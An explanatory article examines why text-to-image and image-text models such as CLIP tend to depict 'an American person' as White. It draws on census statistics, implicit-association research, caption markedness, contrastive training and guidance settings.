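# Nationality as a proxy for race in text-to-image and multimodal models: what the prompt "American" encodes

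## Nationality, race and how image models read a prompt

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written prompts. When a prompt names a nationality, the picture usually contains a face, and viewers tend to assign that face a race even though the prompt named none. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, gave an early system the prompt "an American person" and got pictures of White people with blonde hair, which showed the nationality working as a proxy for race.

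The prompt doesn't specify the person's age, sex, skin, hair or clothes, or the place and lighting. A portrait has to depict each visible feature in some particular way, so the system supplies the details the user leaves out.

### What the word "American" fixes

Nationality is membership of a nation or state. For Americans, it mostly means citizenship, which does not depend on race or appearance. In everyday English, people also use "American" for long-term residents, again regardless of race.

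Race and ethnicity are social categories based on ancestry, appearance or culture. The US government defines the ones its agencies use, and the Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* calls them "socio-political constructs" and says it does not attempt to define them biologically or genetically. The older federal definitions, which current population estimates still follow, are based on where a person's ancestors came from. According to the New York City Department of City Planning's *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population*, "White" in these definitions covers origins in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. An American with four Lebanese grandparents is therefore White in these statistics, regardless of how a stranger would classify them. "Ethnicity" in the same definitions records only whether someone is Hispanic or Latino, and Hispanic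 people may be of any race.

Perceived race is the racial category that a viewer or a classifier (a program that sorts pictures into classes) assigns to a face. A real person's perceived race can differ from the race they report on a form. A generated face has no ancestry or self-reported race, so perceived race is the only kind it has. This makes it awkward to check a model against the census, because the check compares judgments about appearance with data that is mostly self-reported.

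"American" specifies only nationality among the items on this list. It still gives statistical information about the others, because the American population has a particular mix of ancestries, though that mix depends a good deal on who counts it and how.

### The White share of the US population

The United States had about 341.8 million residents on July 1, 2025, the date of the latest official estimates. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States* table, 72.3% of them are White alone, 13.5% Black alone, 6.9% Asian alone, 2.1% American Indian or Alaska Native alone and 0.3% Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander alone, while 4.9% belong to two or more races. "Alone" means that the data record only one race for the person. Hispanic residents, who can be of any race, make up 20.5% of the population, and people who are White alone and not Hispanic make up 56.1%.

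The table's two White shares differ by 16.2 percentage points. The difference consists of people counted as both White and Hispanic, who make up roughly four-fifths of all Hispanic residents. Many of them never described themselves that way. Jensen (2025), in *2020 Modified Age and Race Census (MARC) File*, reports that in the 2020 census 42% of Hispanic people were classified as "Some Other Race" alone, and 73% as "Some Other Race" either alone or with another race. The birth and death records that the Bureau uses to update its estimates have no such category, so its staff move these people into the five standard races. If a person has "Some Other Race" plus a standard race, they drop the first, so someone recorded as White and Some Other Race becomes White alone. If a person has only "Some Other Race", they assign the race of someone in the same household. When that wasn't possible, the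 Bureau at first used the race of a neighbor in the same age group and Hispanic-origin group, but this produced implausible age patterns, so it switched to earlier census, survey and administrative records and a statistical model.

The effect is large. Before any reassignment, the 2020 census counted 61.6% of residents as White alone and 71% as White alone or in combination with another race (U.S. Census Bureau, *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country*, 2021). The estimate for 2025 is more than ten points above the White-alone figure. Real change can't explain much of the difference, because the country gained a net 10 million people or so in those five years, and even if all of them had been White, the share would have stayed below 63%.

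An earlier shift in the opposite direction has a similar cause. The share of people counted as white alone fell from 72.4% in 2010 to 61.6% in 2020, while the multiracial share rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao trace most of the multiracial increase to a new space on the census form where people could write in their family's origins (reported in Fortune, 2025). The Census Bureau then used those answers to classify them.

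KFF's *Population Distribution by Race/Ethnicity* avoids the overlap by putting each person in exactly one group, with Hispanic as its own group. Its 2024 figures are 56.4% White, 20.1% Hispanic, 11.6% Black, 6.2% Asian and 5.1% multiple races, with two much smaller groups making up the rest.

| Count | White share |
|---|---|
| 2025 estimates, White alone, Hispanic people included (U.S. Census Bureau) | 72.3% |
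| 2020 census, White alone or in combination (U.S. Census Bureau) | 71% |
| 2020 census, White alone (U.S. Census Bureau) | 61.6% |
| 2024, Hispanic people as a separate group (KFF) | 56.4% |
| 2025 estimates, White alone and not Hispanic (U.S. Census Bureau) | 56.1% |

The figures near 56% are probably the better starting point for judging pictures when the viewer or classifier can choose "Latino". The 72.3% figure suits a scheme without that option, but poorly, because it includes people whom the Bureau assigned to White by rule and whom a viewer might well place elsewhere. More than half of Americans under 30 now identify with a nonwhite race or ethnic group, according to Brookings' *More than half of Americans under age 30* (2026), so a model that draws mostly young adults should be compared with a different racial mix from one that draws all ages. All these figures include residents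 who are not US citizens, so they only approximate the racial mix of Americans in the legal sense.

The official racial categories were also due to change. The 2024 federal standard merges race and Hispanic origin into one question and makes "Middle Eastern or North African" a separate category, as the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes. That should lower the official White share even if no one changes how they identify. But in September 2026 the Trump administration proposed to stop asking about race in the 2030 census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The proposed rule, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), lists race among "immaterial personal characteristics".

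### How a model connects words with pictures

An image model learns from a very large number of pictures paired with text, and it isn't given any of these tables as instructions.

Wolfe and Caliskan used a system that relied on CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI introduced in early 2021. An image-text model learns to place pictures and their captions close together in one space. Earlier computer-vision programs mostly learned from pictures that people had sorted into fixed classes, such as "dog" or "truck". CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet, so a user can describe any class in ordinary words and ask which pictures fit it best.

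CLIP has a text encoder, a small relative of the language model GPT-2, that turns a caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an image encoder that turns a picture into an embedding of the same length. Training goes through a collection of captioned pictures in batches. For each batch, the program compares every picture with every caption and adjusts both encoders slightly so that the true pairs match better and the false pairs match worse. Nobody supplies a definition of "American". A photograph of a face doesn't show citizenship, so training can only link the word to things visible in pictures, such as flags, uniforms, landscapes and faces.

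The measure of how well two embeddings match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The value ranges from −1, when the arrows point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction.

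Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but an invented example needs only two. Suppose the text "an American person" has the embedding (3, 4), one portrait has (4, 3), and a second portrait has (5, 0). All three arrows have length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is 5×5 = 25 for both portraits. The top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 for the first portrait, a similarity of 0.96, and 3×5 + 4×0 = 15 for the second, a similarity of 0.60. The model ranks the first portrait as the better match for the text. If portraits of White people systematically scored higher than other portraits, the model would associate "American" with White, and a researcher could measure the association without generating any pictures.

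A text-to-image model uses a text encoder to guide how it makes a picture. In the 2022 experiment, a separate image generator, VQGAN, produced a picture, CLIP scored how well it matched the prompt, and the program repeatedly made small changes to the picture to raise the score. Diffusion models, which soon became the usual design, already use text during training, when they learn to remove noise from noisy pictures with the caption as a clue. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, and the embedding of the prompt influences the result at each step.

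An image model generates different people from the same prompt when the starting noise differs, so each prompt produces a distribution of faces. That distribution depends on which faces were paired with which words in training and on how the system samples, so it need not resemble any of the population figures above.

### From word to face, and from face to word

Given the word "American", an image generator produces a picture of a person. Other models answer questions about a photograph they are given. Wolfe and Caliskan, for example, showed portraits to BLIP, another image-text model, and asked "Is this person an American?" The same learned association can influence both kinds of output, but the tasks are different, so a statistic that would justify one output does not necessarily justify the other.

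If a room holds 100 Americans and 100 foreign visitors, and 60 people in each group are White, a randomly chosen American has a 60% chance of being White. A generator that drew White faces for "American" 60% of the time would match that rate. A randomly chosen White person has a 50% chance of being American (60 out of 120), and so does a randomly chosen person who isn't White (40 out of 80). Knowing whether someone in this room is White therefore doesn't help in guessing whether they are American, even though most of the Americans are White.

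US census figures bear on P(White | American), the probability that an American is White. This differs from P(American | White), the probability that a White person is American. Deriving the second from the first requires knowing how common White people are among everyone who might be in the picture, including foreigners. Census figures alone therefore can't justify a model classifying a person with an Asian face as not American.

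### Where a racial association can enter

The earliest possible source of the association is human usage. If people already think of a White person when they hear "American", they will write and label accordingly. Captions can add a further distortion, because their writers may mention race for some people and not for others. Training turns these patterns into distances between embeddings and may strengthen or weaken them. During sampling, the range of faces can narrow further through guidance, a setting that makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. The last possible source is prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image is made and may add a race that the user never mentioned.

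It is hard to tell from the images alone which of these sources is responsible. A run of White faces could come from the captions or the guidance setting, and a varied run could come from balanced training data or a hidden rewrite of the prompt.

That difficulty has grown since 2022. In the early systems, CLIP was often the only model that read the prompt, and researchers could download it and inspect its embeddings. Many image generators in use in 2026 read the prompt with a much larger language model, and in some chat products one model handles both the conversation and the picture. These systems follow detailed descriptions far better, so users who specify a person's appearance are more likely to get it. But companies run many of them as closed services, where outsiders can see the prompt and the picture but little of what happens in between. Measurements of CLIP are still good evidence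 about CLIP and about what a model can learn from captioned web pictures, but researchers have to test a current product to find out whether it behaves the same way.

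## The association between "American" and White in people

People write the captions that image models learn from, and many of those people already link "American" with White. Psychologists measured this link long before text-to-image models existed. Some asked people how American various groups or faces seemed. Others timed how quickly people sorted pictures, because timing can pick up associations that people don't report or don't notice.

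### How an Implicit Association Test works

The timed method is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. A participant sits at a computer and sorts items into categories with two keys. The idea is that sorting goes faster when two categories that the person associates share a key. One widely used version has faces of White and Asian Americans and pictures of American and foreign places, and it runs roughly like this:

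1. The participant sorts faces, pressing the left key for White and the right key for Asian.
2. The participant sorts places, pressing left for American and right for foreign.
3. Faces and places now come mixed together. The left key means "White or American" and the right key means "Asian or foreign".
4. The faces come alone again, with the keys swapped: left for Asian, right for White.
5. The mixture returns with the new keys. Left means "Asian or American" and right means "White or foreign".

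Only the two mixed tasks count towards the score. People tend to be slower at whichever pairing they do second, so half of the participants do them in the opposite order.

The usual score is the difference between a person's average response times in the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that person's times. Suppose someone averages 700 milliseconds when White and American share a key and 820 when Asian and American do, with a standard deviation of 300. The score is 120/300, or 0.4. A score of zero means the pairing made no difference.

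Researchers often summarize a group's scores with Cohen's d, which here is the average score divided by the standard deviation across people. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of people were faster when White and American were paired.

Because the score always comes from a comparison, it can't separate "White goes with American" from "Asian goes with foreign". A test with White and Asian faces also gives no information about Black or Latino Americans. Researchers later adapted the design to image-text models, replacing response times with distances between embeddings.

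### What students said and how fast they sorted

Devos and Banaji (2005), in *American = White?*, ran six studies on how closely people associate White, Black and Asian Americans with the category "American". Their participants expressed strong egalitarian principles, but when 135 students rated how American each group was on a seven-point scale, they rated White Americans highest, Black Americans second and Asian Americans third. According to Kampourakis and Fux (2025), in *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, the question told the students to think of people who were born in the United States and were citizens. The students therefore rated some groups as more American than others even though the people they were asked to consider had the same legal status.

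Response times showed the same pattern. When participants sorted faces along with American symbols, they associated "American" less with both Black and Asian Americans than with White Americans. PsyPost's *The psychological link between whiteness and Americanness begins in childhood* reports that the experimenters told participants every face belonged to a US citizen. In two of the studies, participants described a minority group as more American than White Americans, but their response times still linked White Americans more strongly with "American."

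Devos and Banaji had good evidence that the test was picking up more than a liking for White people, which could have affected the results because "American" is a pleasant word to most Americans. Their Asian American participants implicitly preferred Asian people but still linked "American" more strongly with White. Among White participants, the link to "American" was much stronger than the preference for their own group.

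African American participants did not show the effect, so people raised in the country do not all absorb it to the same degree. White and Asian American participants identified with America equally strongly, but a stronger American identity went with a stronger ethnic identity only among White participants (a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.00 for Asian Americans).

Cheryan and Monin (2005), in *Where Are You Really From?*, suspected that the association could be found without a timed test because the norm against calling Asian Americans less American was weak enough for people to say so openly. They gave Stanford students photographs of men, each with an invented name and place of birth, and asked them to rate the men from 1 to 7 on several traits, including "American". The 86 White American students gave US-born White faces an average "American" rating of 5.76, compared with 5.42 for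 US-born Black faces, 4.79 for Hispanic faces and 4.20 for Asian faces. The 25 Asian American students also rated Asian American faces below White ones, at 3.92 against 5.38.

Birthplace still mattered more than race in these ratings. Asian men born in America scored higher than White men born in England, who averaged 3.25. So the students didn't treat "American" as a synonym for White, and they took birthplace into account, but race still affected their ratings. Population statistics can't explain the remaining gap, because the students already knew where each man was born.

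Only two US-born men represented each minority group in that study, so something peculiar to those men could have affected the ratings. Cheryan and Monin repeated the exercise with 48 more people, using female as well as male faces and giving no names or birthplaces. The Asian American faces again scored lower, at 4.32 against 5.27. *Do You See What I See?* (2025) found that observers are less likely to see people as American if they perceive them as Latino or Asian. Its design is close to the situation with generated pictures because it depends on perceived race.

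### The decline since 2007

These samples were small and consisted mostly of students. In *Who is American?*, Morehouse, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 666,623 people who responded between 2007 and 2023 through Project Implicit, a nonprofit that Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek founded in 1998 and that offers the test online. The overall association was moderate, with a d of 0.50 on the timed test and 0.51 on direct questions. The similar results support Cheryan and Monin's hunch that people don't much hide this belief.

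The strength of the association varied widely between groups. White respondents had an implicit d of 0.86, which on a bell curve would put about 80% of them on the "American = White" side. East Asian respondents had a d of 0.02, which amounts to no association. This differs from the 2005 result for Asian American participants. The difference could come from the samples (student volunteers versus website visitors) or from change over time. *Who Is American?* (Morehouse, Charlesworth and Banaji, 2024), an earlier conference poster on the same research, listed Asian Americans among the groups whose association was weakening fastest.

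Older, Christian and conservative respondents implicitly associated "American" with White more strongly, while gender and education made no difference. The association was weaker in metropolitan areas with more Asian residents or a history of voting for Democrats. Living among Asian Americans may weaken the stereotype, but people who hold it less strongly may also be more likely to choose to live in these areas, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

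Over the period, the implicit association fell by 41% and the explicit one by 47%. Website visitors aren't a random sample, so a change in who visits could produce a false trend. That seems unlikely to explain the entire decline, because all 14 demographic subgroups that Morehouse and colleagues examined moved towards neutral. They also saw signs that the Covid-19 pandemic temporarily interrupted the implicit decline among White Americans, but not among Asian Americans. Fear of infection was probably not the reason. In *The Pandemic and the "Perpetual Foreigner"*, a study of White Americans, blaming China for the pandemic predicted seeing Asian people as more foreign, but local case rates and perceived health risk did not.

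It is less clear than those percentages suggest that the decline has continued. The 2024 poster, which used data only up to 2022, reported larger falls of 47% in the implicit association and 54% in the explicit one. If the methods were the same, the smaller total decline with 2023 included would mean that the association grew again that year. But differences in the respondents chosen or the statistical model could also explain the gap. The published series ends in 2023, when more than half of the original association remained.

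Older figures are more relevant to image models than the latest ones. CLIP's captions date from 2021 or earlier, so if their writers were at all like these respondents, they wrote when the association was stronger than the latest figures show.

### Foreign and inferior are different judgments

People rate Black faces as more American than Asian ones. A single ranking of races, with White Americans at the top and Black Americans at the bottom, can't explain this. Zou and Cheryan (2017) replace the ranking with two dimensions in *Two Axes of Subordination*, building on earlier work by the political scientist Claire Jean Kim. The first runs from inferior to superior and concerns a group's perceived intellectual, economic and occupational prestige. The second runs from foreign to American.

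Foreignness here means how far a group seems to be from the typical American and how close it seems to the typical member of some other nation. In this account, three things define the typical American: devotion to ideals such as democracy and hard work, civic and political service, and an Anglo-Saxon cultural heritage that includes speaking English and practicing Christianity. Heritage, which individuals can do the least to change, has been especially influential in deciding which groups count as more American.

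Two Supreme Court cases illustrate the difference between treating a group as inferior and treating it as foreign. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the court denied Black Americans citizenship because it considered them inferior. In *Korematsu* (1944), it upheld the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans, many of them born in the country, whom the government suspected of loyalty to an enemy nation. *Dred Scott* also shows why the two axes are correlated, since the court used supposed inferiority to exclude people from the nation.

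The table lists each group's position in the model alongside two results from Cheryan and Monin's student participants: the average "American" rating of US-born faces, and the share of each group who said that strangers often took them for foreigners or non-native English speakers.

| Group | Position in the two-axis model | "American" rating (1 to 7) | Often taken for foreign or non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
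| White | Superior, American | 5.76 | 7% |
| Black | Inferior, relatively American | 5.42 | 10% |
| Latino | Inferior, foreign | 4.79 | 21% |
| Asian | Relatively superior, foreign | 4.20 | 34% |

Both columns vary with the foreignness axis but not with the other one. The shares come from small groups (20 Black and 24 Hispanic students), and the gap between the Asian and Hispanic shares could be due to chance.

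Most people think of Black Americans as sharing a birthplace and a language with the White majority, and mainstream culture has adopted much Black music, dance and style. That may be part of why the Black participants in the 2005 study didn't show the "American = White" effect, though the study doesn't establish this. People more often suspect Latino and Asian Americans of having been born elsewhere or of speaking poor English. According to Zou and Cheryan, Arab Americans are seen as even more foreign, since many Americans came to associate them with an enemy after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

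In four studies, Zou and Cheryan found that the model predicted the kinds of prejudice members of each group reported and matched the content of common stereotypes, and that people widely recognized the four positions. However, the model treats each group as a unit, and the evidence on Asian Americans concerns the group broadly, not South Asian Americans in particular. *The impact of Kamala Harris's social identities during the 2024 presidential election* acknowledges this limit when it applies the model to Harris, who has one Black and one South Asian parent.

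If image models have learned this pattern from people, the images they generate for "an American" should underrepresent Asian and Latino faces more than Black ones, relative to their shares of the population. We would have no particular reason to expect a model that had only learned to rank groups by status to underrepresent Asian faces.

### Being taken for a foreigner

The perpetual foreigner stereotype is the assumption that someone who looks Asian or Latino must come from somewhere else, however long their family has lived in the United States. People usually express it by asking "Where are you really from?" Cheryan and Monin call the experience identity denial, meaning that other members of a group fail to recognize a person as one of them.

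Asian Americans notice the association between "American" and White. In one survey, Asian American and White American students reported about the same sense of belonging in America, 2.47 and 2.88 respectively on a scale from −4 to 4. When asked how much other Americans thought they belonged, White students gave a similar rating, 2.96, but Asian American students gave a lower one, 1.41.

The association between "American" and White also affects how people behave. In an experiment on the Stanford campus, a White experimenter asked some passers-by "Do you speak English?" and then had everyone list American television shows from the 1980s. Asian Americans who had heard the question spent 3.11 minutes on the list, compared with 1.34 minutes for those who hadn't. White Americans showed no significant difference. Cheryan and Monin interpreted the extra effort as an attempt to prove that one belongs.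 Only 20 Asian Americans took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

*Unexpected Gains* (Handron and colleagues, 2017) cites two lines of research on more serious harms. Que-Lam Huynh, Thierry Devos and Laura Smalarz found in 2011 that Asian Americans who were more aware of being stereotyped as foreign reported less hope and life satisfaction. This is a correlation, and unhappier people may also notice slights more. Kumar Yogeeswaran and Nilanjana Dasgupta found in 2010 that the more strongly participants linked "American" with White on an implicit test, the less willing they were to hire qualified Asian Americans for national security jobs. Doubts about the applicants' loyalty mediated this link, as one would expect from the foreignness axis.

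### How far to trust the test

People who take an IAT twice often get quite different scores. A 2020 review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the correlation between the two scores at about 0.5, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. That is too low to tell much about a person from a single score. Project Implicit still gives visitors individual results, and Replication Index's *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026), a post on a blog critical of much psychological research, calls this feedback false. In an exchange that Replication Index published, a representative of Project Implicit replied that its scientific advisers had revised the explanations given to test-takers since July 2022, and that its disclaimer already addressed the validity of the interpretations.

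The critics have a strong case about individual feedback, but it applies much less to the results above because they are averages. Random error mostly cancels out over hundreds of thousands of people. It also widens the spread of scores, which makes d smaller than it would otherwise be.

The test's defenders have a harder time showing that it predicts behavior. A 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) led by Greenwald found an average correlation of about 0.27 between IAT scores and behavior or judgments. In 2013, critics led by Frederick Oswald found a correlation of about 0.15 for studies of race and ethnicity, which explains roughly 2% of the variation between people. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek have replied that small effects add up when they affect many people, or the same people repeatedly. That's true of small effects in general, but it doesn't show that the correlation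 between IAT scores and behavior is causal.

The evidence specific to nationality is also correlational. Kurdi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates of implicit bias*, found that a stronger implicit link between White and American, and between Asian and foreign, predicted anti-immigrant voting across US counties on 18 ballot measures. But county-level results don't show how individuals voted, and conservative counties might well score high on both for other reasons. A newspaper column from the 2008 presidential campaign, reprinted as LibreTexts' *What me biased*, describes a study of individuals in which people who had more difficulty classifying Barack Obama as American were less likely to support him. Opposition to Obama could just as easily have caused the difficulty as resulted from it.

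Some critics also argue that the IAT measures familiarity with a culture's stereotypes and not personal belief. This objection is serious if the aim is to call someone prejudiced, but it matters less for captions, because a writer can repeat a cultural habit without believing in it. The association also appears in studies that don't use the IAT. *Whites Are Granted the American Identity More Swiftly than Asians* reports it with priming, in which a brief cue comes just before the item to be judged, and also reports that training could remove it. Cheryan and Monin found the association without timing responses, when students rated a man born in America as less American because his face was Asian.

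## How a nationality word acquires a typical face in training

Many caption writers associate "American" with White, but an image model is trained only on pictures and the captions written for them. The association can reach the model only if it affects the writers' choice of words and training turns that choice into a difference between embeddings.

### The contrastive objective

CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions by a method that Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, call contrastive learning. For picture i in a batch of N pairs, training tries to reduce this quantity:

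loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / (exp(s(i,1)/τ) + … + exp(s(i,N)/τ)) ]

Here s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies the differences between similarities. The fraction is the probability that the program matches the picture with its own caption when picking one from the batch. A second term does the same for each caption, with the program picking from the pictures.

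Suppose a batch has three captions, and one picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.28 and 0.25 to the other two. With τ at 0.01, its own caption gets a probability of about 88%, and the 0.28 caption gets nearly all the rest. Training then adjusts both encoders to widen the gap in similarity between the picture's own caption and the others.

The model lowers its loss by using any feature of a picture that helps distinguish the right caption from the wrong ones. When a caption contains "American", a flag in the picture helps, and so does a face if the faces paired with "American" differ on average from those paired with other captions. The model learns little from a single pair, but over millions of pairs the effects of accidental features cancel out, and it learns to associate the word with the features that regularly appear with it.

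With unlimited data and flexible enough encoders, the loss is lowest when s/τ equals the following, give or take a constant:

log [ p(picture, caption) / (p(picture) × p(caption)) ]

The model learns to associate a picture with a caption according to how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A large number of White faces beside "American" is therefore not enough to create an association. If White faces were equally common beside every other caption, the word would not help predict race, and the model would not learn to link it with White faces.

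### Whom captions name by race

Linguists call a form "marked" when it carries an extra sign that something departs from an assumed norm. Nikolai Trubetzkoy introduced the term for pairs of sounds, and Roman Jakobson extended it to meanings. For example, "lion" covers the male, while "lioness" adds an ending for the female. If a caption writer calls a Black American "African American" and a Korean American "Korean", but a White American just "American", then "American" on its own ends up mostly beside White faces.

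Web captions tend to state a worker's gender when it is unusual for the job. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and found that captions stated the gender in 68% of the examples showing female mechanics, compared with 30% of those showing male mechanics. Across 62 occupations, captions used female words less often when more of the pictured workers were women (a correlation of −0.46).

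The evidence on race is more limited. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (2022) comes closest to a direct count, though it concerns crowd workers' answers to questions about photographs, not captions. For the 799 questions in the VQA 2.0 dataset that contained the word "race" or "ethnicity", it checked which nationality words people gave alongside which racial words.

| Racial words in the answers | Most common nationality answer | Share |
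|---|---|---|
| White, Caucasian | American | 33% |
| Black, African | American, including "African American" | about 65% |
| Asian, Oriental | Chinese | 42% |

These answers complicate the simple account of markedness. Naming Black Americans by ethnicity still calls them American, because "African American" contains the word. Respondents mostly described the Asian people in the photographs by another nationality, most often Chinese, then Japanese and Indian. That fits the psychologists' finding that Americans perceive Asian Americans as more foreign than Black Americans. CLIP's text encoder encodes a phrase as a whole, so it can represent "African American" differently from plain "American", but some of the association may carry over through the shared word. However, the sample is small, and the respondents had to name a race, which people writing ordinary captions don't have to do.

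The captions an image-text model writes are indirect evidence of how its training captions mention race. When Wolfe and Caliskan had BLIP describe portraits for their study of "American", it mentioned race for up to 36% of the Asian people and up to 18% of the Black people, but for none of the White people. BLIP learned to write captions from existing ones, so the most likely explanation is that those captions also mentioned race unevenly, though training could have exaggerated the difference.

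### CLIP and the unmarked person

To test whether CLIP had learned the same pattern, Wolfe and Caliskan used the 86,744 photographs in the training set of FairFace, a collection of faces that crowd workers had sorted into seven racial or ethnic groups. They compared each face with seven texts that each named a group, such as "a photo of a Black person", and an eighth that named none, "a photo of a person". They counted a face as unmarked if the eighth text had the highest cosine similarity to it.

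CLIP gave no racial label to 47.9% of White faces, just under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5.0% or less of Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. Picking one of the eight texts at random would leave 12.5% of faces without a racial label, so White faces were far above chance and the last five groups were far below it. CLIP still gave a racial label to slightly more than half of the White faces.

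Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar the embeddings were within each group. White faces had the lowest average similarity, 0.573, and Indian faces had the highest, 0.626. They took this as a sign that race plays a smaller part in how CLIP represents White people. Alternatively, the photographs of White people may have varied more in other ways, such as setting or clothing.

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) tested CLIP for hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group. The researchers blended photographs of people who identified as Black, Asian or Latino into photographs of White people, in 21 steps. At the midpoint, CLIP matched 69.7% of the Black-White women with "Black" over "White", 75.8% of the Latina-White women with "Latina" and 89.1% of the Asian-White women with "Asian". The effect was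 much weaker for men, at 53.8% in the Black-White series and absent in the other two. Psychologists had found the opposite in human viewers, who showed a stronger effect for men's faces than for women's.

The same study found that a face's similarity to "person" correlated strongly with its similarity to "White" (0.60 to 0.82, depending on the series) and weakly with its similarity to the minority labels (0.11 to 0.40). As a Black man's face turned into a White man's, its similarity to "Black" changed, while its similarity to "White" hardly moved. In CLIP, the label "White" therefore adds little information to "person".

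Both studies concern the word "person". They make a similar default for "American" plausible, but it also requires caption writers to omit race more often when they call a White person American than when they call someone of another race American.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much this habit could matter. Suppose that 58% of photographs of Americans show White people, and that 10% of the White people but only 3% of everyone else are captioned with plain "American". In 10,000 photographs, 580 White people and 126 others would have that caption. White people would therefore appear in 580/706, or 82%, of the pictures captioned "American".

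Every caption in the example could be true. The White share rises from 58% to 82% only because writers use the bare word "American" more often for White people than for others. If they used it for 10% of each group, the share would stay at 58%.

An ideal contrastive model and an ideal image generator would learn different things from these pictures. The contrastive score depends on how often each kind of picture gets the caption, so it reflects the ratio of 10% to 3%. At a temperature of 0.01, this ratio produces a gap of only about 0.012 in cosine similarity. A generator learns which pictures go with a caption, so it would draw White faces 82% of the time. That share depends on White people appearing in 58 of every 100 photographs, whereas the gap in cosine similarity would be the same if they appeared in 30. Converting an association in CLIP's embeddings into a share of generated faces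 therefore requires knowing the mix of pictures.

### How guidance narrows the range of faces

Most diffusion models add guidance when they make a picture. At each step, the program estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At w = 1, this is ordinary generation from the prompt. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from no prompt.

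With idealized guidance, the model samples pictures in proportion to p(x) × p(c|x)^w, where x is a picture and c is the prompt. The first factor is how common the picture is in general, and the second is how likely the picture is to have that caption, raised to the power w. In the invented example, the odds of a White face are then (58/42) × (10/3)^w, so each increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

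| Guidance w | Odds of a White face | White share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt has no effect) | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 15.3 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 51.1 to 1 | 98% |

Some users choose much higher guidance settings. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) used 8.0 to make portraits with Stable Diffusion XL. Under the formula, about one face in 21,000 would not be White at that value. This is not a forecast, because real samplers only approximate the formula. They apply guidance to noisy, half-finished pictures, and raising a probability to a power at every level of noise doesn't give the same result as doing it once to finished pictures. The noise estimates are also imperfect, and the program takes a limited number of steps (50 in *GLEaN*).

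Another weakness of the example is that it treats all the pictures in a group alike. A photograph of an Asian American athlete holding a flag may be far more likely to have the caption "American" than one of a typical White office worker. High guidance favors the pictures that fit the caption best, so a few such photographs could keep the non-White share well above the formula's figure. The non-White people shown could also be less varied, with athletes and soldiers in place of ordinary people.

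### Who appears in the open training sets

OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training pictures, so researchers examine similar public collections. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in about 108 million pictures. The software labeled roughly 28% of the people White, about four times as many as the next largest group, Black. Race was unclear for more than half of the people, so White people make up more than 55% of those with a racial label. The true share may be higher, since the classifier put White people in the "unclear" class more often than others.

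The audit also counted captions that name a country or use its adjective. Among pictures with people, the United States came first at 603,457, just ahead of India at 601,939. The US figure is about 0.6% of all pictures with people, so a model has to learn what an American looks like from a small part of its data. The true US count is probably lower, because a search for country words would presumably also catch phrases such as "Latin American".

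The racial mix of those 603,457 pictures would be the most direct evidence on how "American" acquires its typical face, but Girrbach and colleagues report race only for the whole collection and for other subsets, such as pictures whose captions mention crime. Researchers could do the count themselves by requesting the racial labels, which the team offers to share.

Anyone using the classifier to measure this association would need to consider how it learned its categories. To find training examples, the researchers searched captions for country names that they had assigned to racial groups. They put the United States under White, and also under Black to include African Americans, but not under Latino or any Asian group. Three models then had to agree on each person's apparent race, so a caption alone didn't decide the label. Even so, "American" helped to find examples of White and Black faces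 but not Asian ones, so the classifier's training data already contained part of the association it might be used to measure.

Seven of the ten countries with the most pictures of people have White majorities, including France, Germany and Australia, so a White face doesn't identify one nation. A model can therefore associate "American" strongly with White faces even if it associates those faces only weakly with the United States. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) matched faces with countries using words such as "honest" and "smart". LaCLIP, a variant of CLIP, matched White faces most often with the United States for "honest" and with Ukraine for "smart", each with little more than a third of the matches. It matched Middle Eastern faces most often with the United Arab Emirates for both words, 84% of the time for "honest" and 72% for "smart".

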